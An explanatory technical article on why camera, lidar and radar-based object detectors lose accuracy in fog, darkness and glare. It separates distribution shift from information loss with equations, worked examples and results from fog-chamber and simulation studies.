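# Why machine-learning classifiers fail in fog, darkness and glare: distribution shift and sensor degradation

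## What are distribution shift and sensor degradation?

A classifier is a learned function that assigns an input, such as a camera image, to a category. An object detector also locates the object. Cars and drones depend on both, and engineers train most of them on images taken in clear air and good light. In fog, darkness or glare, the error rate can rise steeply even though the training objective was correctly specified. The cause is usually a combination of distribution shift, where the input no longer resembles the training data, and sensor degradation, where the sensor records less about the scene. The two need different remedies, but a single accuracy figure for foggy images doesn't separate their effects.

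In October 2022, the French research centre Cerema built a street scene with a parked car, a crosswalk and road signs in a chamber that produces fog on demand. It filmed 100 pedestrians walking the same route in clear air, medium fog and dense fog. Visibility, the distance at which an object's contrast falls to 5% of its clear-air value, was about 23 m in the medium fog and 10 m in the dense fog. *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin* (2023) reports how YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, performed on the daytime images. The detector scored about 0.7 in clear air for pedestrians carrying little or nothing, about 0.6 in medium fog, and below 0.1 in dense fog. The scale runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding people without false alarms.

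In the dense fog, pedestrians disappeared from the camera image once they passed the crosswalk, halfway down the scene. The people labelling the images could not see them either and had to use a thermal camera. So no software using only the visible-light image could have avoided some of those misses.

Detectors newer than YOLOv3 have the same weakness. In *Environment Setup and Model Benchmark of the MuFoRa Dataset*, Fadl, Schön and colleagues (2025) placed a pedestrian dummy at distances of up to 50 m from a test vehicle. YOLO11x, a newer detector, found the dummy at every distance in dry air but missed it at the longer distances when visibility was low. Such detectors give each candidate object a confidence score, and the team discarded everything below 0.5, so the dummy produced no output once its score fell below that level. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled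 Fog Degradation* (2026) describes the same mechanism in a detector of small drones. As contrast fell, detections dropped below the confidence threshold, and the share of drones found fell from 0.919 in clear air to 0.382 by the third step on the fog scale.

### What a test score covers

To train a classifier, engineers collect $n$ examples, each of which pairs an input $x_i$ with its correct label $y_i$. They choose a loss function $\ell$, a number that is small when the prediction $h(x_i)$ agrees with the label. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one; in practice engineers use smoother versions, because the usual training methods need a slope to follow. Training is then a search for the function $h$ with the lowest average loss:

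$$\hat{R}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h(x_i), y_i\big)$$

The engineers want a low expected loss on future inputs, and they use the average loss on their examples as a substitute. Kouw and Loog (2018) explain in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* that this substitution requires the examples to be independent draws from the same distribution as the future inputs. In that case, the measured error of a finished classifier on $n$ fresh test images lies, with probability $1-\delta$, within $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2n}$ of its true error. For 10,000 test images and 95% probability, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points.

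The guarantee comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the mean of the distribution the sample came from. It does not cover any other distribution. A million more clear-weather images would make the estimate of the clear-weather error more precise, but would still provide no guarantee about the error in fog.

Adding a few foggy images to the training set barely helps, because they hardly change the average loss. Of four large driving datasets the Cerema team compared, only BDD100K contained any foggy images, and they made up 0.18% of it. Even with the right loss function, a classifier could get every one of them wrong and lose at most 0.18 percentage points of accuracy on the whole dataset.

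### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between training and use in $p(x,y)$, the probability of meeting an input $x$ together with a label $y$. This probability factors as $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, where $p(x)$ is how often each input occurs and $p(y \mid x)$ is how likely each label is given the input. Covariate shift is the special case in which $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ does not (preface to *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, edited by Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela and three colleagues).

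The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so the rule linking picture to label, $p(y \mid x)$, has not changed, but the training set contained no cartoons. A change in $p(y \mid x)$ itself is usually called concept shift. Kouw and Loog give the example of a prognosis system for flu patients, where doctors later begin to count more outcomes as "complications".

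Covariate shift leaves the right answer for each input unchanged. Amos Storkey argues in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* that it does no harm if the model of $p(y \mid x)$ is correct everywhere. Trained classifiers are not. They are accurate where the training examples were dense, but errors elsewhere barely affect the average loss, so training does little to correct them. A classifier still gives an answer for an out-of-distribution input, one that would be very unlikely under the training distribution, but training has hardly constrained that answer.

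Weather is a different problem from adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters to make a classifier fail. In *Larger is not Better*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) describe adversarial noise as imperceptible and dependent on knowledge of a specific model, whereas fog is visible and independent of the model. Because the two problems differ, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, measure robustness to weather and similar distortions by average performance across cases, and adversarial robustness by the worst case among changes below a small size limit.

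### Sensor degradation and irreducible error

Sensor degradation is a loss of information about the scene in a sensor's output. The cause can be the air (fog scatters light before it reaches the lens), the lighting, or the sensor itself (dirt on the lens). This loss leads to irreducible error, which even the best possible classifier makes because the input does not fully determine the label. Given an input $x$, the best possible classifier picks the most probable label and is wrong with probability $1 - \max_y p(y \mid x)$. The irreducible error is the average of this probability over all inputs.

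Kouw and Loog explain unavoidable error with a system that predicts heart disease from cholesterol alone. Some healthy people have the same levels as some ill people, so no threshold separates the groups. Fog creates the same kind of overlap between street scenes. Suppose a patch of the image covers a crossing where a pedestrian is present one time in five. In clear air, the patch shows whether a pedestrian is there, so the unavoidable error is close to zero. In fog so dense that the patch is plain grey either way, a classifier makes the fewest errors by always answering "no pedestrian". It is still wrong 20% of the time, because it misses every pedestrian.

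More training on images from the same camera cannot lower that figure. A different sensor might, because irreducible error depends on the input rather than the scene. For example, Cerema's thermal camera still showed pedestrians who were no longer visible in the ordinary camera's images.

### The four combinations

Either condition can occur without the other.

| | Sensor records the scene well | Sensor records less of the scene |
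|---|---|---|
| **Input resembles the training data** | Neither: a model trained on clear days, on a clear day | Degradation without shift: a model trained on fog, in the same kind of fog |
| **Input differs from the training data** | Shift without degradation: the same model behind a new but sharp camera | Both: a model trained on clear days, in fog |

Storkey opens with the example of a company that has developed recognition software for its own cameras and wants to sell it for use on others. Kouw and Loog describe a hospital that installs a new MRI scanner, whose images differ from those of other scanners because of its configuration, calibration and protocol. Systems trained on the old images do badly on the new ones. If the new scanner is as good as the old one, its images still contain the information needed to classify them, and labelled images from it, or a suitable correction, could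 restore accuracy.

If a model is trained and tested in the same dense fog it will meet in use, its test score will be poor but will reliably indicate how it will perform, because the test images come from the same distribution. More data of the same kind will not remove the irreducible part of its error.

Existing terms do not always distinguish these cases. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) uses "acquisition shift" for a change in how a device records an unchanged anatomy, such as a different scanner or a different resolution. The term would cover both a swap between equally good scanners and a loss of detail.

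### Why covariate shift describes fog only in part

Storkey's chapter describes domain shift, in which the way a scene is recorded changes. Let $x_0$ be the scene itself, which no one observes directly, and let $x = f(x_0)$ be the recorded input. The relationship between scene and label, $p(y \mid x_0)$, is the same in all weather, so a person on the crossing is still a person in fog. But fog changes $f$, which generally changes $p(y \mid x)$.

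The change does lasting damage only if $f$ can't be undone. Storkey gives the example of gamma correction, a curve that remaps the brightness of every pixel. Software can estimate the curve, reverse it and give the old classifier the kind of image it was trained on. Thin fog is sometimes similar, since a correction can stretch the reduced contrast back out. Dense fog maps many different scenes to practically the same image, so no correction can tell them apart. In the invented crossing, a plain grey patch on a clear day meant empty asphalt, so the probability of a pedestrian given that patch was near zero, but in dense fog the probability given the same patch is one in five. A classifier that had learned the clear-day relation perfectly would therefore underestimate the probability of a pedestrian in dense fog.

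*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) describes a healthcare provider whose records marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19, while public data put the share in the region between 75.7% and 90.3%. A blank could mean that a patient was unvaccinated or that a pharmacy had not reported the vaccination to the provider. The paper proves that if the records flag which entries are missing, a change in the rate of missing entries is ordinary covariate shift, provided that what goes missing does not depend on the hidden values. Without flags, $p(y \mid x)$ changes, and the best linear predictor from the old data can do arbitrarily worse than always guessing the average.

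Those theorems concern values that go missing at random, whereas fog hides distant objects first. The reasoning about the flag still applies, because a whole foggy image often contains its own flag. A washed-out background indicates that a blank patch is weak evidence of empty space. Seen this way, fog is covariate shift into a region of inputs where the irreducible error is high. But a flag helps only a classifier trained on enough fog to link it to the right answer, and it may be faint in patchy fog or at night.

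The effect of fog also depends on what the label $y$ means. If $y$ means "a pedestrian is visible in this image", then "no pedestrian" is the correct label for a patch that dense fog has blanked out, and the fog causes no error. If $y$ means "a pedestrian is there", which is what a driver cares about, the fog has changed the relation between image and label. Cerema's labels come from a thermal camera, so its dense-fog scores use the second meaning.

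The distinction matters in practice because many methods for coping with shift assume that something stays fixed. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that such methods can often handle part of a covariate shift but offer no guarantees once $p(y \mid x)$ changes. This is a little too pessimistic as a general rule. Zhou and colleagues show that, in their setting, labelled old data and unlabelled new data are enough to find the best predictor for the new conditions, because the form of the information loss is known. That predictor's error still cannot fall below the irreducible error.

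### Why training sets contain so little fog

Dense fog is rare. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) puts thick fog at 0.01% of typical driving in North America. At that rate, 10,000 hours of recorded driving would include about one hour of thick fog. The paper also reports that even in foggy regions, fog with visibility below 50 m occurs at most 15 times a year. Both of the paper's figures rest on a study of fog in Europe, so the North American one is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

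To find bad weather, Bijelic and colleagues drove 10,000 km through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland in February and December 2019. They recorded 1.4 million frames and labelled every hundredth one, which gave them about 5,500 labelled frames in clear weather, 4,000 in snow or rain, 1,000 in light fog and 1,000 in dense fog, defined as visibility below 100 m. They found that extreme weather was local and changed quickly. They still considered the bad-weather frames too few to train on, so they trained on the clear frames alone and kept the rest for testing.

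Older datasets are skewed further towards clear weather because of where and in which season their makers recorded them. Fog data is also harder to collect because some tests in real fog would put people at risk. Someone then has to label the images, and labelling those from Cerema's densest fog required a second sensor.

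## What does fog do to a camera, a lidar and a radar?

A camera collects light already in the scene. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, and a radar does much the same with radio waves. Fog droplets scatter visible and laser light strongly but barely affect radio waves, so fog hides more from a camera or lidar than from a radar.

### The fog equation

Fog droplets scatter some of an object's light away before it reaches the camera lens, and they scatter daylight from elsewhere into the lens.

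To calculate the first effect, take a thin layer of fog of thickness $dx$. It removes a fraction $\beta\,dx$ of the light passing through it, where the attenuation coefficient $\beta$ is larger for denser fog. Over a distance $d$ these losses compound, and the fraction of the object's light that arrives is the transmittance:

$$t = e^{-\beta d}$$

The second effect is known as airlight. Suppose the surrounding daylight has the same brightness $A$ everywhere. A layer at distance $x$ then sends an extra $\beta A\,dx$ of light towards the camera, and a fraction $e^{-\beta x}$ of that gets through. Adding up all the layers between the camera and the object gives

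$$\int_0^d \beta A\, e^{-\beta x}\,dx = A\,(1-e^{-\beta d}) = A(1-t)$$

If $J$ is the brightness a pixel would have in clear air, its brightness in fog is therefore

$$I = J\,t + A(1-t)$$

The value of $t$ is close to 1 for a nearby object, so the pixel shows the object, and falls towards 0 with distance, until the pixel has brightness $A$ whatever is there. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (Dai, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2019) describes this as the standard optical model for fog and uses it to add artificial fog to clear photographs.

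The formula for visibility follows from the same equation. Take a black object ($J=0$) in front of a horizon of brightness $A$. Its contrast with the horizon is $(A-I)/A$, which equals $t$. At a distance equal to the visibility $V$, this contrast is 5%, so $e^{-\beta V} = 0.05$ and

$$V = \frac{\ln 20}{\beta} \approx \frac{3.0}{\beta}$$

By definition, fog reduces visibility to less than 1 km, which corresponds to an attenuation coefficient $\beta$ of at least 0.003 per metre. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (Hahner, Dai and colleagues, 2019) simulates fog as dense as $\beta = 0.06$ per metre, where visibility is 50 m. In that fog the transmittance is $e^{-1.2} = 0.30$ at 20 m, $e^{-3} = 0.05$ at 50 m and $e^{-6} = 0.0025$ at 100 m.

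The distance $d$ is measured along the line of sight. Hahner and colleagues point out that driving datasets usually record depth instead, which is measured straight ahead from the image plane. At the edge of a camera view 100° wide, an object at a depth of 20 m is 31 m away, so the transmittance is about 0.15, whereas using the depth would give 0.30.

Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving*, tested the predicted pattern in Cerema's fog chamber. They moved three panels, which reflected 5%, 50% and 90% of the light, away from a camera on a test car. As the fog thickened, the bright panel looked darker, the dark panel looked brighter and the middle one stayed about the same. The equation predicts this, because fog pulls every brightness towards $A$. They also fitted a curve to brightness against distance, and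 it matched well, but it had four adjustable parameters, so it is weaker evidence than the behaviour of the panels.

### Why distant objects disappear from the image

Consider two surfaces side by side at the same distance, such as a coat and the wall behind it. The airlight is the same for both and cancels when one brightness is subtracted from the other:

$$I_1 - I_2 = t\,(J_1 - J_2)$$

Fog therefore shrinks contrast by the factor $t$. With a perfect camera, this would lose no information, because software that knew $A$ and $t$ could recover the clear image exactly from $J = (I - A(1-t))/t$. But real cameras round brightness to whole levels and add noise, and neither the rounding error nor the noise shrinks with $t$.

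Suppose the coat and the wall differ by 40 of a camera's 256 brightness levels in clear air. With $\beta = 0.06$, the difference is 12 levels at 20 m and 2 levels at 50 m. At 100 m it is a tenth of a level, so rounding would usually give both surfaces the same value in a noise-free image.

Noise sets a similar limit. Photons arrive at random moments, so a pixel that collects $N$ photons on average has a typical error of $\sqrt{N}$. Suppose a pixel filled with fog collects 10,000 photons, with an error of about 100. A surface half as bright as the fog would differ from the fog by 5,000 photons at close range and by 250 at 50 m. At 100 m the difference would be only 12 photons, far below the error. Dividing by $t$ restores the contrast but enlarges the error by the same factor. *SynFog* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a real photograph, where the noise was stronger in denser fog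 after software had stretched the contrast.

Averaging over 100 pixels cuts the error tenfold, to about 10 photons per pixel, which makes the 12-photon difference at 100 m just detectable. Large shapes therefore remain detectable after fine detail is lost. In the chamber, too, textures became indistinguishable, so a detector could use only the difference between an object and its background.

### Lidar: weaker echoes and false ones

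A lidar's light crosses the fog twice, once on the way out and once on the way back. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, show that uniform fog multiplies the echo from an object at range $R$ by

$$e^{-2\alpha R}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the attenuation coefficient at the laser's wavelength, usually about 905 nanometres. Fog scatters near-infrared and visible light about equally, so the same value of 0.06 per metre can serve for both sensors.

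| Distance | Share of an object's light that reaches a camera | Lidar echo as a share of its clear-air strength |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 55% | 30% |
| 20 m | 30% | 9% |
| 30 m | 17% | 2.7% |
| 50 m | 5% | 0.25% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of a lidar's range in fog. Velodyne's HDL-64, a common roof-mounted model, can detect an object that reflects 80% of the light at up to 120 m in clear air. Echoes also weaken with the square of the distance, so in this fog the object's echo is as faint at about 26 m as it is at 120 m in clear air. For an object that reflects only 10%, as dark clothing might, the range falls from 50 m to about 17 m.

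In *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019) tested four lidars in the Cerema chamber. When visibility was below 40 m, all four could detect a panel that reflects 90% of light only at distances well under 25 m. The panel had become wet and may have reflected light like a mirror, so the researchers treat these distances as upper bounds.

Fog also produces its own echoes. Each droplet reflects a little light back, and the combined echo is strongest within a few metres of the sensor. A basic lidar records only the strongest echo of each pulse. If the fog's echo is stronger than the object's, the lidar places a point in the fog and misses the object. In the chamber, these false points formed a cloud around the sensor.

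The number of false points in each direction depends on what lies behind the fog. Hahner and colleagues show a road with a hill on one side and open land on the other. The hill's echo was usually stronger than the fog's, so few false points appeared on that side. The lidar recorded many on the open side, where there was nothing solid nearby.

More laser power extends the range, but eye-safety rules limit it. Echoes from the fog can also interfere with automatic power control. In the chamber, the lidars ran at an average power level of 5 out of 7, and the team suspects that strong early echoes from the fog led the software to reduce the power. One of the four lidars, a version built for dusty work on combine harvesters, had a modified lens and a tinted cover, which reduced false points but also shortened its range in clear air.

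If an object's echo is still the strongest, the lidar records the correct distance and fog changes only the intensity. When the lidar discards the echo, software that works from the resulting points cannot recover the object. Some of that loss happens inside the sensor, when it reduces the light signal of each pulse to a few peaks. In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) recorded the full signal before this step. They placed vehicles 10 to 20 m away in a car park, behind fog from a fog machine. In the hardest recordings, where echoes had on average less than 40% of their clear-air strength, the vehicle's echo was the strongest peak for only 11.6% of the rays aimed at it and among the three strongest for 34.9%.

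Typical lidars keep only two or three peaks, so they would discard most of these echoes. The full signal can still contain them, but Ikeda and colleagues have not yet reported how many a detector could recover.

A lidar's performance in fog depends on droplet size as well as visibility. At a visibility of about 13 m, all four lidars in the chamber did worse in fog with small droplets than in fog with large ones. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) compares simulations based on visibility with ones based on droplet sizes. The two gave comparable results in moderate fog, but the paper recommends using droplet sizes for dense fog.

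### Radar: a clear path and a coarse picture

Car radars work at about 77 GHz, where the wavelength is 4 mm. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) gives the size of fog droplets as about 1 to 40 micrometres, so the wavelength is 100 to 4,000 times a droplet's diameter. Particles this much smaller than the wavelength scatter very little. Most of the small remaining loss comes from absorption, which depends on the total amount of water in the air.

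Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in a fog-filled room at 120 to 160 GHz in *Measured LWC-Specific Fog Attenuation and Frequency Scaling in Low-THz Channels*. At 120 GHz it was 5.4 decibels per kilometre for each gram of water per cubic metre (10 decibels is a factor of ten). They estimate that fog with 50 m visibility contains about 0.5 grams per cubic metre, which gives a loss of 2.7 decibels per kilometre, compared with about 260 for the lidar in the example above. A 120 GHz radar would therefore receive about 94% of the echo it would get in clear air from an object 50 m away, and the lidar would receive 0.25%. The loss rises with frequency, so a 77 GHz radar should receive slightly more.

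*Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) explains that rain affects radar more than fog does because raindrops can be nearly as large as the radar's wavelength. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) gives a loss of about 10 decibels per kilometre for 77 GHz radar in heavy rain of 25 mm an hour. Over the 100 m round trip to an object 50 m away, that is 1 decibel, or about a fifth of the signal's power.

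Radar's long wavelength limits its angular resolution. The smallest angle a radar can resolve is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna array, so resolving 1° takes an array about 22 cm wide and resolving 0.1° takes one more than 2 m wide. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (Srivastav and Mandal, 2023) gives a resolution of 1° for recent car radars and 0.1° horizontally for a good lidar. At 50 m, those angles span 87 cm and 9 cm, so two people walking side by side could merge into a single radar echo. Pedestrians also return weak echoes, and nearby surfaces can reflect radio waves like mirrors, creating echoes where nothing is present.

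Fog degrades radar very little, but in any weather radar records less about an object's shape than a camera or lidar does. This is one reason engineers combine sensors.

### All the sensors in the same fog

The Seeing Through Fog project's road recordings contained little dense fog. Bijelic and colleagues also captured 35,000 frames in the Cerema chamber and labelled 1,500 of them. They recorded in day and night lighting, at visibilities of 30, 40 and 50 m, with a camera, a lidar, a 77 GHz radar and a gated camera. The gated camera fires a brief laser flash and opens its shutter a fraction of a microsecond later, so light scattered back by nearby droplets arrives while the shutter is closed.

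To compare the sensors, the team measured entropy, which is high where the values in a small patch of an image vary widely and zero where they are all the same. As visibility fell, the camera and the lidar degraded, while the radar changed little. The gated camera suppressed most of the scattered light. Entropy is an imperfect measure of what a sensor detects, because random noise also raises it.

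Comparing the gated camera with the ordinary one shows how much of the damage comes from airlight. In the earlier camera tests, at a visibility of 30 to 40 m, the ordinary camera showed only highly reflective objects such as a construction sign, while the gated camera still showed the pedestrian dummies at the far end of the chamber. The gated camera's own light crossed the fog twice, so attenuation affected it more than it would affect an ordinary camera by day, but the gated camera avoided most of the glow from the droplets in front of it. The chamber is only 30 m long, so these recordings don't show how the sensors compare at longer distances.

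### Darkness

In the dark, a camera collects fewer photons. The random error in a count of $N$ photons is $\sqrt{N}$, so the relative noise is $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 1% for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100. Software can correct the lower brightness by multiplying every pixel by a constant, but this amplifies the noise too, so it cannot recover small differences between surfaces that the noise hides.

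A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves. A car at 50 km/h travels 46 cm in a thirtieth of a second.

Lidar and radar supply their own illumination. Bijelic and colleagues recorded an outdoor scene as daylight faded and found that the camera's output degraded while the lidar's and radar's did not. The gated camera, which has its own laser, still captured the parts of the scene the laser could reach but lost those lit only by daylight.

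### Glare

A camera pixel can measure brightness only up to a limit. A 12-bit camera records anything above that limit as 4,095, so a surface twice as bright as the limit and another ten times as bright get the same value, and no later correction can recover the difference. Only the saturated pixels lose this information. A shorter exposure would preserve the bright areas but make the dark ones noisier, which is why many car cameras combine several exposures.

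Light scattered inside the lens or in the air adds a veil of brightness around the saturated area. As with airlight, software could subtract this brightness if the amount were known, but the extra photons also add noise that subtraction can't remove.

Fog makes glare much worse. In the camera tests, Bijelic and colleagues parked a second car in the chamber with its high beams pointing at the camera. Visibility was 50 to 60 m, better than in the test where the ordinary camera could still show the construction sign. Even so, the headlights created large blobs of light that hid everything in front of and near the oncoming car. Beyond about 15 m, the contrast between the three test panels quickly vanished.

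### Water, dirt and ice on the lens

Fog hides distant objects first, but a dirty lens affects near and far objects alike. Dirt on the lens is too close to be in focus, so a speck smaller than the lens opening blocks only some of the light for each pixel. It dims a broad area slightly instead of leaving a sharp black spot. This mostly changes the image, but a lump of mud that blocks all the light from some directions removes that part of the scene entirely.

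A water drop bends light, which shifts and blurs the image behind it. Software could in principle undo a known shift, but strong blur makes fine detail weaker than the noise. Ice and dried dirt also scatter light, so low sun or headlights can reduce contrast across much of the image.

A lidar's pulse passes through the sensor's cover twice, going out and coming back, so a film on the cover that lets 70% of the light through leaves 49% of the echo.

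Dirt on the lens stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves past, so an object hidden in one frame may be visible in the next. In uniform fog, later frames don't reveal a hidden object unless the car gets closer to it.

### Where real fog departs from the equation

**Patches.** The equation uses one value of $\beta$ for the whole scene, but in patchy fog the transmittance depends on the total fog along each line of sight, $t = e^{-\int \beta\,dx}$. A bank 10 m thick with $\beta = 0.3$ hides an object behind it as much as 50 m of the uniform fog in the example, but leaves everything in front of it clear. Two cars at the same distance can therefore look very different. Ikeda and colleagues made their fog patchy for this reason. The fog in Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark follows the equation even less closely, because an algorithm draws it over photographs without using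 distance.

**Light sources.** The equation also assumes that airlight has the same brightness $A$ everywhere. This is reasonable under an overcast sky but can fail even by day. When Hahner and colleagues added fog to computer-generated street scenes, their software sometimes took $A$ from a patch of blue sky and produced bluish fog. At night, most of the light comes from headlights and street lamps, so the airlight varies across the image. Xie and colleagues list the assumption of uniform airlight as a main weakness of the standard model, along with its neglect of light that the scene reflects into the fog. Light from a car's own headlights must also cross the fog twice, so an object lit only by them fades roughly as $e^{-2\beta d}$, as it would for a lidar.

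**Multiple scattering.** In fog with $\beta = 0.06$ per metre, light travels 17 m on average between scatterings, so it scatters about three times over 50 m. An object's light is treated as lost in the equation after the first scattering, but fog droplets scatter mostly forwards, so some of it still reaches the camera from a slightly wrong direction. This light blurs outlines and puts halos around lamps. In a lidar, scattered light takes a longer path and arrives late, which smears the echo. The 5% transmittance at 50 m is therefore only the share of light that still forms a sharp image, and the total that arrives is somewhat higher.

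## How much of the failure is lost information, and how much is unfamiliar input?

A hypothetical detector examines one patch of an image at a time and reports an object when the patch's contrast with its surroundings exceeds 0.2. In clear air, an object has a contrast of 0.4 and an empty patch has none, and noise adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each measurement. The threshold is ten standard deviations from both contrasts, so the detector is almost never wrong.

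Fog multiplies the contrast by the transmittance $t$ but leaves the noise unchanged. At $t = 0.30$, the value at 20 m in the dense fog of the earlier examples, an object's contrast is 0.12, which is four standard deviations below the threshold, so the detector misses nearly every object. A threshold of 0.06 would err about 0.1% of the time. At $t = 0.05$, the value at 50 m, the contrast is 0.02, no larger than the noise, and even the best threshold errs about 31% of the time.

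Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, give the general formula behind these figures. If objects and empty patches are equally common and the noise is normally distributed, the smallest possible error is

$$Q\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the two average contrasts, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $Q(z)$ is the probability that a normally distributed value lies more than $z$ standard deviations above its mean.

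| Distance | Contrast of an object | Error with the old threshold | Error with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.22 | 8% | almost 0% |
| 20 m | 0.12 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 30 m | 0.07 | 50% | 5% |
| 50 m | 0.02 | 50% | 31% |

An error of 50% means the detector reports nothing, which is right for the empty half of the patches. At 20 m, almost all of this error comes from unfamiliar input, because the objects are still easy to separate from the background but the detector learned its threshold in clear air. At 50 m, 31 of the 50 percentage points are irreducible error, and a better threshold would remove only the other 19.

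### The retraining test

Nobody can calculate the best possible detector for a real street. Researchers can approximate it by training a second detector on degraded images and seeing how much performance returns. This takes three scores: $S_{\text{clear}}$ for a detector trained and tested on clear images, $S_{\text{shift}}$ for the same detector tested in fog, and $S_{\text{retrained}}$ for a detector trained and tested in fog. The share of the loss that retraining recovers is

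$$R = \frac{S_{\text{retrained}} - S_{\text{shift}}}{S_{\text{clear}} - S_{\text{shift}}}$$

Any accuracy the detector regains through retraining must come from information that was still in the foggy images. The remaining loss of accuracy may be due to missing information or to the retrained detector being imperfect.

A clean comparison needs the same scenes with and without fog, which are hard to record in real weather. Panwar and colleagues therefore built their FogDrive dataset in a driving simulator. It contains 666 drives of 20 seconds, half by day and half at night. Each camera frame has one clear version and three foggy ones, with visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m. They computed the fog with the standard equation, using the simulator's exact distance for each pixel.

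For their test on camera images, they trained one YOLOv8-m detector on clear frames and one on each fog density, all with the same settings. They tested on 7,188 frames per density and measured mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1. A detector gets a high mAP if it finds most of the vehicles and gives them higher confidence scores than its false alarms. The detector trained and tested on clear frames scored 0.692.

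| Visibility | Trained on clear frames | Trained on the same fog | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 165 m | 0.561 | 0.693 | 101% |
| about 100 m | 0.459 | 0.716 | 110% |
| about 50 m | 0.272 | 0.647 | 89% |

In the densest fog, the detector trained on clear images lost 0.420, and retraining recovered 0.375, or 89% of the loss. So most of the loss in this experiment came from unfamiliar input.

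FogDrive's clear-trained detector lost 61% of its mAP in dense fog, and a threshold set too high does not explain the loss. Panwar and colleagues counted every detection with a confidence above 0.001, and mAP depends on the order of the confidence scores, not on their level. The invented detector would keep a nearly perfect mAP at 20 m, because objects there still have more contrast than empty patches. The visual features that FogDrive's detector relied on must therefore have become less useful for telling vehicles from background.

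### Why training in fog can beat training in clear air

Two of the fog-trained detectors scored at least as well as the clear-trained one did in clear air. Panwar and colleagues attribute this to FogDrive's labels, which cover vehicles only up to 100 m away. Fog with a visibility of 100 m or more therefore hides none of the labelled vehicles completely, but it fades the texture and colour of the background, which leaves the detector with fewer distractions.

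The result is consistent with fog removing information. Lost information limits how well the best possible detector can perform, and the detector trained on clear images was not the best possible. Turgeman and Tirer prove that, in a simple two-class problem, discarding the right irrelevant detail lowers a classifier's error for any finite, balanced training set. Fog may have had a similar effect here. The simulated fog also adds information about distance, which the clear image doesn't record directly, because each pixel's haziness depends on its distance.

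Chance may also account for some of the difference. Panwar and colleagues report one score per detector, with no spread across repeated training runs, so 0.693 against 0.692 is a tie. The lead is larger at 100 m, where the share of vehicles found rose from 0.623 to 0.673, while the share of detections that were correct fell from 0.808 to 0.773.

A recovery above 100% also means the clear-air score is not an upper limit. If 0.716 is the better estimate of what this type of detector can achieve, the share recovered in dense fog falls from 89% to 84%.

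### What the simulation leaves out

The 100 m limit makes the dense-fog result look better, because fog hides nearby vehicles least. FogDrive also labels a vehicle only if at least five lidar points fall on it. Panwar and colleagues checked the labels against the simulator's record and found that the labels covered more than 99% of vehicles within about 40 m but only 72% of those 70 to 100 m away. The test therefore gives most weight to nearby vehicles, and labelling more distant ones would probably have lowered the share recovered.

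The simulated fog is also easier for a detector than real fog. The equation adds no photon noise. In the densest setting, a vehicle that differs from the fog by 100 brightness levels at close range still differs by 1.5 levels at 70 m, and a detector can learn to use that difference in a noise-free image. In a real camera, noise of 1% would be about as large. The simulated fog is also uniform, even at night, when real fog glows around lamps, and each detector was tested at exactly the density it had trained on. The 89% is therefore probably too high for a real road.

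The results for separate vehicle classes in dense fog are hard to explain by distance alone. Compared with clear air, the score for trucks fell from 0.498 to 0.400 and the score for vans and large SUVs fell from 0.740 to 0.674, but the score for ordinary cars rose from 0.839 to 0.867. Panwar and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to vehicles between 50 and 100 m away, which they consider unresolvable, but distance should have lowered the score for cars too. Perhaps the detector still found the larger vehicles but had more trouble telling the classes apart. The scores are not broken down by distance, so this can't be checked.

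### Fog too thick for retraining

In thicker fog the same test gives a very different answer. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* compares a drone detector trained on clear video frames with one trained on an equal mix of clear and foggy frames. From its scores, retraining recovered 63% of the loss at the lightest of ten fog levels, 73% at the third, 60% at the sixth and only 13% at the tenth. In that thickest fog the retrained detector scored 0.093, compared with 0.567 for the clear-trained detector in clear air. (This score also rewards precise boxes, so it isn't comparable with FogDrive's.)

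The collapse results from how the researchers simulated the fog. They had no distance measurements, so they used a formula that puts the thickest fog at the centre of the frame, where most of the drones are. In a frame 1,920 pixels wide, the transmittance at the centre is about 11% at the lightest fog setting, 1.3% at the sixth and 0.2% at the tenth. A drone 100 brightness levels darker than the sky would be only about one level darker at the sixth setting and a fifth of a level darker at the tenth. The images store only whole brightness levels, so rounding erases most of the drones at the centre.

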